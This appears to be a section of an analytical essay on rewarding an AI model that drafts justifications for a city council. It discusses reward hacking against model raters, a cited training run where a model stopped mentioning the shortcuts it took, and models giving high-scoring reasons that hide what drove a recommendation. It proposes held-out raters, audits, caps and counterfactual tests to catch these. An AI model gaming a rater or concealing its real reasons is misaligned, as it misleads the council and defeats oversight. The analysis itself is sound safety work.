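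Suppose the council's assistant knows that free buses would clean the air and help people reach jobs, but would end the night service. A reward for persuasion would train it to mention the first two effects and omit the third. Rewarding the DQI score does little better at this stage, since two complete reasons earn the top code for justification. It does better once a resident asks about the night buses, because ignoring the question then lowers the score by three points, while the reward for persuasion doesn't fall if the listener still agrees.

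That advantage depends on the rater. A model trained against a language-model rater is also learning to persuade the rater that its text deserves a 9.

### When a model stops mentioning its reasons

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that shows another risk. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

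The model did not take fewer shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them.

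Rewarding good reasons could have a similar effect. Suppose the council's assistant recommends free buses mainly because most of the letters asked for them. If "the whole city would breathe cleaner air" scores higher than "most people who wrote want this", the assistant will learn to give the reason about cleaner air. The number of letters could still decide what it recommends, but it would no longer tell the council so.

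Google's result comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, and it concerns a penalty on reasoning that a model writes for itself. A DQI reward would instead apply to a justification written for the public, which people don't expect to include every thought behind it. Google's result is still a reason for the council to keep the reward away from the assistant's working notes, so that someone can compare them with the justification. Google also avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

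Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That improvement may not help much here. The codebook awards a point for praising bus riders, so a model that praises them to earn the point isn't breaking any rule.

### Safeguards

The council could keep one rater out of training, preferably from a different company than both the assistant and the training rater, because models may give their own writing higher scores. If the training rater's scores keep rising while the outside rater's stay flat, the assistant is probably learning to exploit quirks of the training rater. *Rubric Dropout* detected the problem this way. The check fails when the raters share a mistake, such as when both read D leniently. It also gets weaker if the council trains twenty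 versions of the assistant and keeps the one that the outside rater scores highest, because the assistant has then been selected for that rater's scores too.

Human auditors can catch mistakes that models share, and they can check facts, which the DQI doesn't cover. If one text in twenty resembles D, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. The auditors still have to recognise it, and people often disagree about justification. They should look at the highest-scoring texts as well as a random sample, since texts that exploit the rater will tend to score highest.

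Keeping the codes separate works well for monitoring training but less well for preventing gaming, because a lenient rater gives D full marks on every code. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, and leaving out 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best. This method probably suits long rubrics better than the DQI. If the council dropped two of the four codes at random and added up the rest, every text's average reward would halve, so A and D would stay in the same order.

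A cap on the reward would do more to limit the effect of disagreement between raters. If no total above 6 earned extra reward, A and D would both get 6 from strict and lenient raters alike, and *q* would no longer matter. But a speaker who praises bus riders and calls the budget worry fair, without giving any reason, already scores 5. It would be better to reward only the level of justification, capped at 2, the code for one complete reason. Neither courtesy nor a second thin reason would then add to the reward. Training should stop once nearly every draft reaches this cap, because after that most differences in reward will come from the rater's mistakes.

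None of these measures shows whether a stated reason affected the decision. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The council can test this more easily with an assistant than with a resident, because it can run the assistant again with one fact changed. If the assistant says it recommends free buses because shops would sell more, the council could tell it that sales would not change. If the recommendation stays the same, perhaps another reason was enough, so the council should remove the stated reasons together as well as singly. If the recommendation is still the same with all of them removed, they probably had little to do with it. The test is worth running, though a model trained on it might learn to recognise it.

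The strongest check is an outcome that the score can't influence. To test whether the assistant has learned what people value, the council could ask some residents what they think of a free pass for people on low incomes, keep their answers out of training, and see whether the assistant predicts those answers from the residents' earlier comments.

The council could also test whether the assistant's explanations help readers find mistakes. Zhu and colleagues' measure sorts answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judged it correctly without an explanation. It then calculates how often readers judge correctly with the explanation in each group, and averages the four rates. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if most of the answers are right. In their experiments, changing the style of explanations did not help readers, but adding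 outside information, such as the results of a fact check, did. For the council, that might mean printing the bus company's accounts next to the claim that fares pay for a third of the service.

### The case for a cap or a filter

A score can be too crude to pick the best text and still be good enough to reject the worst. Han, Shin and colleagues recommend using model judges to reject the worst. In their comparison of five language models, the judge and the human raters agreed on the two weakest but disagreed on the best. This is weak evidence, since two raters choosing at random would pick the same pair one time in ten. One of the weak models also often stopped mid-sentence, which is an easy fault to spot.

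The council could use the level of justification in this way for the assistant's drafts. It would discard drafts that give no complete reason and let residents rank the rest, much as members of a group do with the Habermas Machine. The score would then not affect whether the council heard A's argument or B's. The assistant would still learn to get past the filter, but only by connecting at least one reason to its proposal. Residents can check whether fares pay for a third of the service, which gives them more to argue with than a bare "keep fares".
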